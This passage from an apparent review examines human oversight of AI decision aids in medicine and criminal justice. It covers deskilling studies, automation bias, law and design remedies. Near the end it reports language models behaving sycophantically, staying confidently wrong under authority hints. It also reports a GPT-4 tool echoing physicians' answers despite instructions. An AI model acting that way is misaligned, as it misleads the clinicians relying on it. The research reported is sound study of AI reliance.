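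The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

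This was a comparison over time, and other things changed too. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that busier doctors may be more tired or have less time. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

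The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. A loss of unaided skill cannot easily explain a lower rate when the AI was helping, but a group of patients with fewer adenomas would explain both this fall and the fall in the unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues add that the largest falls were at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, which could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

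Critics also cite the study's other measures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas per examination or advanced adenomas. The first point is weak, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, much like the main result. The second is stronger, because advanced adenomas, which matter more, held steady at about 0.06 per examination. In their reply to critics, published with the letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and two coauthors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

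In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They found no loss in the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
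| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the period of AI use were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas, 0.69, is below that range. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. They had also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. If doctors still partly expect the software to mark the screen, they could do worse on days without AI and recover once it is permanently removed.

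Pathology appears to have no counterpart to either study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish work. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call for researchers to follow young pathologists over time. Pathology would suit such research because a laboratory could give its staff the same kind of test each year, using stored slides with known diagnoses and no AI, and compare them with staff at laboratories that have not adopted AI.

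Evidence from patient treatment is more limited. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that radiation oncology staff said they had become less skilled at planning treatments by hand and at checking plans. These are recollections, and nobody had measured the staff's skill before the AI was introduced.

Trainees face a different risk, which is that they may never learn the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises randomised experiments in which school pupils practised mathematics with unrestricted AI help and then did worse without it than pupils who had never had it. An AI tutor designed to support learning avoided most of the harm. In medicine, by contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed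 better than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

### The case for removing the override

A reviewer who can catch many of the aid's errors may still do harm by rejecting the aid when it is right. Suppose, for example, that a pathologist and a more accurate aid read the same 1,000 slides.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist alone right | 810 | 40 |
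| Pathologist alone wrong | 140 | 10 |

The pathologist alone is right on 850 slides, and the aid alone on 950. Suppose the pathologist sees the aid's answers and behaves like the average person in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, who kept a right answer despite wrong advice 80% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to right advice 34% of the time. The pathologist then corrects 32 of the aid's 50 errors but also rejects about 92 of its right answers. The final reports are right on 890 slides, 40 more than the pathologist alone and 60 fewer than the aid alone.

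If the pathologist corrected 32 of the aid's errors, they could reject at most 32 of its 140 right answers, or 23%, and still match its accuracy. Matching a better aid is harder because there are fewer errors to correct.

Real reviewers have fallen short in the same way. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues would have done better by always following the software, as would the pathologists in the lung trial by Guo, Zhang and colleagues.

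Amin and colleagues reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. In their model, if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person with AI, however much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. Green adds that a reviewer who can't catch the AI's errors still takes the blame for them, which lets the vendor and the agency that chose the software avoid it.

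On this view, some tasks should pass to the aid alone. That conclusion follows only under certain conditions:

- **The aid alone beats the person using it**, on the cases and equipment where it will work, as judged by a standard that neither of them influenced. Beating the unaided person is not enough, because the person with the aid may do better than both.
- **The measured outcome covers what matters.** A score for rearrest leaves out whether a sentence is just, and survival leaves out what a patient is willing to endure. If errors differ in seriousness, the comparison has to weigh them.
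- **The person has no useful information that the aid lacks**, or has a way to enter it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual cases as reasons to let a person override a rule. A court could allow a judge to correct a wrong criminal record without allowing a general override.
- **Somebody tracks the aid's errors and can switch it off.** A careless pathologist harms one laboratory's patients, while a faulty update can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installs it.

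Bail comes close to meeting these conditions in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law limits the decision to the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. Even there, a rule with no override would bind the 10% or so of judges who beat the algorithm. In Dane County the first condition fails, because following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Some people would reject an automatic rule in either place, however accurate, because they think only a human should decide to jail someone.

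In pathology, the lung trial is a strong result for one AI on 658 selected cases, but it would need repeating on another hospital's slides and scanners. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes a possible laboratory without pathologists, in which the referring physician takes responsibility for an AI's diagnosis. A human would still be responsible, but the first and fourth premises would no longer hold, because that physician would usually lack the training to check a slide.

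Treatment is furthest from meeting the conditions, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on a different treatment. A randomised trial could still compare the results of an aid working alone with those of clinicians using it. Routine refills would be a sensible place to start.

Institutions could hand over only part of a task, letting the aid settle the cases in which it has proved most accurate and leaving the rest to people. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, although they warn that this association may not be causal. But this makes the remaining human work harder. Pathologists who see only difficult slides get less practice at recognising ordinary ones, and they won't notice if the aid starts to fail on the slides they no longer read.

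Green argues that if people can't catch an aid's errors and the aid is not accurate enough to work alone, governments should not use it at all, rather than let it decide without review.

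## What the law requires of human review

Lawmakers and courts often allow an imperfect aid as long as a person reviews its output, but they differ in what they require of that person. A Wisconsin judge who sees a COMPAS score must also see written warnings and give other reasons for the sentence. The European Union will require trained reviewers who have the authority to override the system. In American medicine, the most detailed rules apply to the software's maker, and the doctor's duties come mainly from negligence law.

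### *Loomis* and the written warnings

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The report also said that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

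Loomis argued on appeal that the score had denied him due process because Northpointe kept the formula secret, the scores described groups rather than individuals, and COMPAS took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record, even if he couldn't check how the software weighed them. It also reasoned that other factors had made the sentence individual and that using gender made the scores more accurate.

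But the court limited what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

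- The developer has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

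The limits are hard to apply. The court said judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone, but it also said they may use a low score to divert someone from prison, which is the same decision. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. If a judge would have ordered probation without the score and orders prison with it, the score determined the sentence, however many other factors the judge lists. The only evidence in *Loomis* about whether this had happened came from the sentencing judge, who said after Loomis challenged the sentence that it would have been the same without COMPAS. Researchers who measure over-reliance would not accept a person's own recollection as proof of what they would have decided unaided.

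An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that the warnings would do little to make judges sceptical, partly because they give no indication of how serious the problems are. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders' risk does not learn whether to treat a black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, a 4 or still an 8. Loomis's expert witness testified that the court did not know which state's population COMPAS was comparing Loomis with. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the justices, having refused a brief from Northpointe, repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers.

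The warnings may still have some value. A defence lawyer can cite them, and the duty to give independent reasons gives an appeal court something to examine. Abrahamson would also have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. But warnings alone have a poor record, as in Skitka and colleagues' flight-simulation experiment. A local figure would probably help a judge more than a general warning, for example that 40 of every 100 Wisconsin defendants with this score reoffended within two years.

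### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of *Article 14* (European Commission) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the drafting record does not explain why.

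Awareness is a low standard, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. Article 14 is mostly about what the developer provides, such as a warning on a police officer's screen, but the bias also depends on things only the police force controls, such as how much time the officer has for each case.

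The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, has separate duties under Article 26. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists the main ones:

- follow the developer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to competent people and give them the support they need
- monitor how the system performs
- suspend its use and inform those concerned if it poses a risk.

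These duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Setting | Route to high-risk status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Policing, prisons and courts | The Act lists the use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
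| Pathology and treatment software | The software is a medical device under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III includes tools that police or prison authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, as long as the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. It also includes tools that assess the risk of becoming a victim of crime. The European Commission gives the example of software that rates the danger to victims of domestic violence, as Spain's VioGén does. Some listed systems can avoid high-risk status if they pose little risk, for instance because they barely influence the decision. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and the Commission says that domestic-violence tools do so, which would exclude them.

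A simple checklist may fall outside the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. It is arguable whether the Act covers a tool like the PSA, because software estimated the weights from data but anyone can add up the points by hand.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned anyone in the EU from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The preamble includes nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car among its examples. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime based on objective, verifiable facts. Violating any of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

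Medical software is high-risk by the other route if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions. The effect on hospitals may still be limited. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Commission may restrict the AI Act's application where product law already has similar requirements. Systems on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly later, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A private laboratory could therefore keep using an older cancer detector for years without the new oversight duties.

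The Omnibus also softened the general duty to make sure staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the people who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence.

Article 14 protects the judgment of the person who uses the system, but others may read the result later. Sanz Gallardo (2026) points out in *AI that suggests solutions* that a Spanish judge deciding on protective measures can receive police information that VioGén has already shaped. The judge may never have used the software or seen how it works.

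### Decisions based solely on automated processing

European data-protection law already has its own rule on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for certain contracts and for decisions that a law authorises. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prisons.

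An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. But a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

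Under the SCHUFA ruling, how much human judgment goes into a decision is a question of evidence. The case concerned credit contracts, so it is unclear how far courts will extend the ruling to prisons or hospitals. Staff in Catalan prisons almost always keep the risk level that RisCanvi calculates. This looks like the pattern in the SCHUFA case, but a court would need to know how often staff would have decided differently without the calculated level.

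A pathologist who examines every slide and then checks an AI's flag is clearly making the decision. But in a European version of the later stages of Utah's pilots, software would issue prescriptions before a physician saw them, so the pilot would need to fit one of the GDPR's exceptions. The GDPR sets stricter conditions when an automated decision uses health data.

### When American medical software escapes FDA review

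The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs count as medical devices in the United States. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a 2016 law that is. Under that law, a program for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
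3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what data the program uses, how it works and how well it did in tests. The program should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient.

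Two of the FDA's examples show how the test works. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with the same diagnosis and demographics. One ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor the full study reports. It also summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on the drugs' labels. The FDA does not regard it as a device. The other ranks treatments for depression but leaves out the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

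The two differ in what the doctor can look up, not in how good the advice is. A doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read several trial reports, and the exemption doesn't depend on whether anyone reads them. PETRUSHKA would probably count as a device in the United States anyway, because patients use it too and the exemption covers only software for professionals.

Software that analyzes images fails the first criterion whatever its maker discloses. The FDA includes pathology images in this criterion, so a program that looks for cancer on a biopsy slide is always a device. A program that takes the pathologist's written diagnosis and lists suitable drugs may be exempt. To check a slide on which the software found nothing, the pathologist has to read the whole slide again, although a flag on a slide is easier to check than a drug recommendation.

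Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its output. Sepsis alerts are therefore devices, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. Software that predicts longer-term risk from ordinary medical information may not be regulated. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, which the tumour-cell experiment modestly supports.

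The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The main change concerns programs that give a single recommendation. The FDA still says that a specific directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise meets the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The agency still has not defined when a decision is "time-critical".

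Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. They call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

Allowing single recommendations may do less harm than it seems. In the radiology experiment described earlier, a list of possible diagnoses misled physicians more often than the model's standard answer did. The greater difficulty is deciding when only one option is appropriate. The maker decides this first, and if it decides wrongly, the doctor may never see the alternative.

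### Who answers for a mistake

American patients who sue a doctor for negligence generally must show that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused them harm. The doctor is responsible for the decision whether or not it followed the software's advice. Patients may also have claims against the hospital or the software's maker. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product, which should make claims against makers easier. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

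*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) explains how the traditional standard of care applies to a doctor who uses AI.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Legal risk if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Low |
| Standard care | Rejects it | High |
| Unusual care | Follows it | High |
| Unusual care | Rejects it | Low |

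On this view, the AI's advice doesn't affect a doctor's liability, which depends only on whether the doctor followed standard care. That encourages under-reliance, because doctors have a legal reason to reject unusual advice even when it is right. Price and colleagues concluded that doctors were safest using AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway.

Ordinary people judge doctors somewhat differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged doctors more favorably for following advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection. The participants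 seem to have given doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI's advice.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested how AI affects whether people hold a radiologist liable for a missed finding. In one case, the radiologist failed to see bleeding in the brain. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleeding, compared with about 56% if there was no AI and 50% if the AI had also missed it. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

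These experiments used short written cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, follow a judge's instructions and argue with each other. Most claims also never reach a jury. However, doctors can still worry about what a jury would decide without knowing the answer.

Suppose a radiologist rejects 1,000 AI flags for bleeding, each with a 2% chance of being right. Twenty of those patients have bleeding that the radiologist missed. If all 20 sued and jurors decided as they did in the experiment, the radiologist would lose about 15 cases, compared with about 11 if there had been no AI. The radiologist can avoid that risk by ordering another scan for all 1,000 patients, 980 of whom don't need it, at someone else's expense. When a further check can settle the question, legal risk mostly leads to unnecessary tests. When no check is available, as with many drug doses, the doctor can reduce the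 risk only by following the AI's advice.

The legal pressure to agree with the AI is weaker when the AI finds nothing. A radiologist who missed the same bleeding as the AI fared only slightly better on liability than one who missed it without AI, and the difference could be due to chance. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore more likely to make doctors accept false alarms than trust a clean result.

American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the pressure on them comes from the public blame that Albright describes. Spanish officials face a mixture of legal pressure and public blame, according to Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*. An official who departs from the software's result must justify it in writing and takes the blame if someone is hurt, while one who follows it can attribute the harm to the procedure.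 The argument is drawn from documents and earlier research, and it does not show how often officials give in to these incentives.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

Green objects to rules that require human oversight mainly because they make flawed tools acceptable. A legislature or court that doubts a tool can approve it on the condition that a person reviews its output. The doubts remain, and if the reviewer can't do what the rule assumes, the rule gives the public only a false sense of security.

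*Loomis* fits this description well. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use because it expected judges to keep those doubts in mind. The FDA's exemption fits even better, although Green was writing about government decisions. If a doctor can in principle review the basis for a recommendation, the agency doesn't review the program, so human oversight takes the place of testing.

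The AI Act is less open to the objection, because it adds oversight to other duties. Developers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check their data and meet standards of accuracy. The duties to train reviewers, monitor the system and suspend it do not depend on an official noticing that a particular score is wrong. For example, a police force could discover from its records that the software underrates a certain kind of threat, and stop using it.

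Martínez Cristóbal calls human oversight in Spain a legitimating fiction because officials lack the time and support to disagree with the software. That may be true of current practice, but the Act's duties don't apply to police tools until December 2027, so it can't show that those duties fail. Whether they work will depend on enforcement. A police force could technically meet the training requirement with an hour-long course, and monitoring will reveal little unless someone records what officers would have decided without the software.

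Before a government agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using the tool at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a chance to review and approve the plan. The FDA had similar evidence when it reviewed Galen Second Read as a medical device, because it had results from pathologists using the software. A maker whose program qualifies for the exemption does not have to show the FDA such evidence.

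## Ways to reduce over-reliance

Whether human oversight works depends partly on the aid's design, because how and when people see wrong advice may affect how often they follow it. A good remedy helps people keep their right answers when the aid is wrong and still accept its advice when it is right. A general warning to distrust the aid may help people resist wrong advice but also make them more likely to reject correct advice.

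### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to show the aid's reasoning so that a person can spot mistakes in it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that earlier experiments mostly failed to find this benefit. It suggests that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the aid is competent. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians handled wrong advice no better when it came with an explanation.

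In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A person can do the task alone, check the aid's answer or accept it unchecked. If checking an explanation takes almost as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip the check. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

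They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and did so more when they were easier to follow. People also over-relied less when they were paid more for a right answer. Higher stakes did not reduce over-reliance in Johnson's experiment with an invented disease, perhaps because anyone can check a maze route by tracing it, while extra effort may not settle an uncertain diagnosis.

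By this reasoning, a heat map is useful when software flags a slide but not when it finds nothing. A judge given the facts behind a risk score can check them against the court record, but cannot check the prediction itself.

Later work shows that even evidence people can check may mislead them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

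| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting an answer with a supportive citation was usually sensible. In the first column, CORA was right in 121 of 144 disagreements, and the physicians gained 93 right answers while losing 15. When CORA was wrong, the citations made physicians more likely to accept its answer. Across the whole study, physicians rejected right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times, so under-reliance was still more common than over-reliance.

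The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused these differences. Every physician saw citations, and those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. A stronger test would randomly attach relevant citations to half of the same wrong answers and irrelevant citations to the other half.

People can also rely on an AI's written explanation instead of checking its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. The underlying documents were one click away, and participants rated them the most useful source of information. But they used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, unless that explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

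One alternative is to explain only part of the answer, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. People can check the answers to both tasks themselves, which they can seldom do for decisions about bail or treatment.

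### Committing to a judgment first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with an AI that gave explanations. Participants either made their own choice before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for its suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

The 199 participants, who were not recruited as experts, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and then chose a substitute for it. The simulated AI was wrong about the ingredient on a quarter of the scored questions. The first two rows below come from Buçinca and colleagues, and the third is a rough calculation from those two rows.

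| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better. It didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also used correct advice less. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations.

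Time pressure makes the effect harder to predict. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites research in which people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their decision. Time pressure sometimes increased their reliance on the AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

The best test with doctors is a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first.

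| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Sampled cases where the AI's list included all the physician's first diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The differences in overall score and time were not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The physicians who went first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's advice. Afterward, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the advice probably helped them, though some of the gain may have come from looking at the case again.

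The last row of the table points to a problem with asking the physician first. The physicians had pasted their answers into the system, and its analysis tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them, which made it less useful as a check. Software could avoid this by analysing the case before the physician enters an answer and hiding the result until afterwards.

Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so their trial gives little information about which order better protects physicians from wrong advice. But it suggests that asking physicians to commit to an answer first can reduce the benefit of good advice. People may also think less carefully if they know the AI comes next, like the pathologist in Articulate Pro who left a doubtful spot to the software.

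### Confidence signals

If an aid is wrong more often on some cases than others, a signal could show people when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested such a signal on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

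ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration, explains how the traffic light worked. Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 85%, ratings of 60%, 75% and 90% would produce a red light because their average is 75%.

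Physicians with the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives no separate results for right and wrong advice. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, the two aids together may have raised scores by 15.2 points on the cases with wrong advice and left the others unchanged. They may also have raised scores by 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and lowered them by almost 5 on the others, because physicians had become suspicious of good advice. Since the same physicians got both the reminder and the lights, it is also unclear which of the two helped.

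Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a warning light look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

| | Half of 1,000 recommendations wrong | 5% of 1,000 recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on right advice | 100 | 190 |
| Share of red lights that are correct | 80% | 17% |

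In the second column, a physician who rejected every recommendation with a red light would reject almost five correct ones for each wrong one. The light would still be useful if it led to a quick check.

Language models may also detect planted errors more easily than real ones. A model may give a low rating to a mistake that a researcher inserted because it would not have made that mistake itself. It is more likely to rate its own mistakes as correct, and other models may make the same ones.

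Confidence ratings from language models are a poor signal of when to rely on them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that misleading hints in dental and facial cases lowered the models' accuracy much more than their stated confidence. When the hints seemed to come from an authority, the models were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases, in which many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

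Comparing the aid's past outputs with known answers would give a more trustworthy signal. A laboratory could run its software on stored slides and find, for instance, that 70 of 100 slides with a certain score contained cancer. It could then show that figure whenever a new slide got the same score. It would need to repeat the comparison after changing its scanner, and perhaps when its mix of patients changed.

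The way an AI's probabilities are presented also affects how people rely on it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked members of the public to check photographs of skin for signs of cancer with an AI's help. Correcting the AI's stated probabilities to match its real accuracy did not significantly change how people relied on it. People adjusted their reliance better when they saw the corrected probabilities as frequencies, such as 7 in 10 similar cases.

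A good confidence signal can still fail if people ignore it. In the French biopsy experiment by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the AI's confidence was low in all five readings where it led a pathologist to miss a cancer. Bail and treatment decisions also lack a complete set of known answers from which to build such a signal.

### Adapting or withholding advice

Some people follow wrong advice much more readily than others, so software could adapt to the user. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried this with online participants who solved logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. The researchers made the AI give wrong answers to some of the puzzles and recorded who accepted them. After two such tests, they could predict with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half of participants who over-relied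 most. Easy puzzles were better than hard ones for identifying these people, because many people follow the AI when a puzzle is hard.

The software then hid the AI's advice from the over-reliant group whenever the AI was uncertain. Everyone else still saw it, since they were better at starting from wrong advice and reaching the right answer. In a second experiment, this made the over-reliant group more accurate and made little difference to the others.

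These results depend on the unrealistic assumption that the simulated AI was always uncertain when its answer was wrong and certain otherwise. The software therefore hid exactly the advice that would do harm. A real aid is sometimes confident when it is wrong, and hiding its uncertain advice would also hide some correct answers.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted an AI aid to how much its users trusted it at each moment. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The software therefore gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. The most successful version reduced errors of reliance by 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

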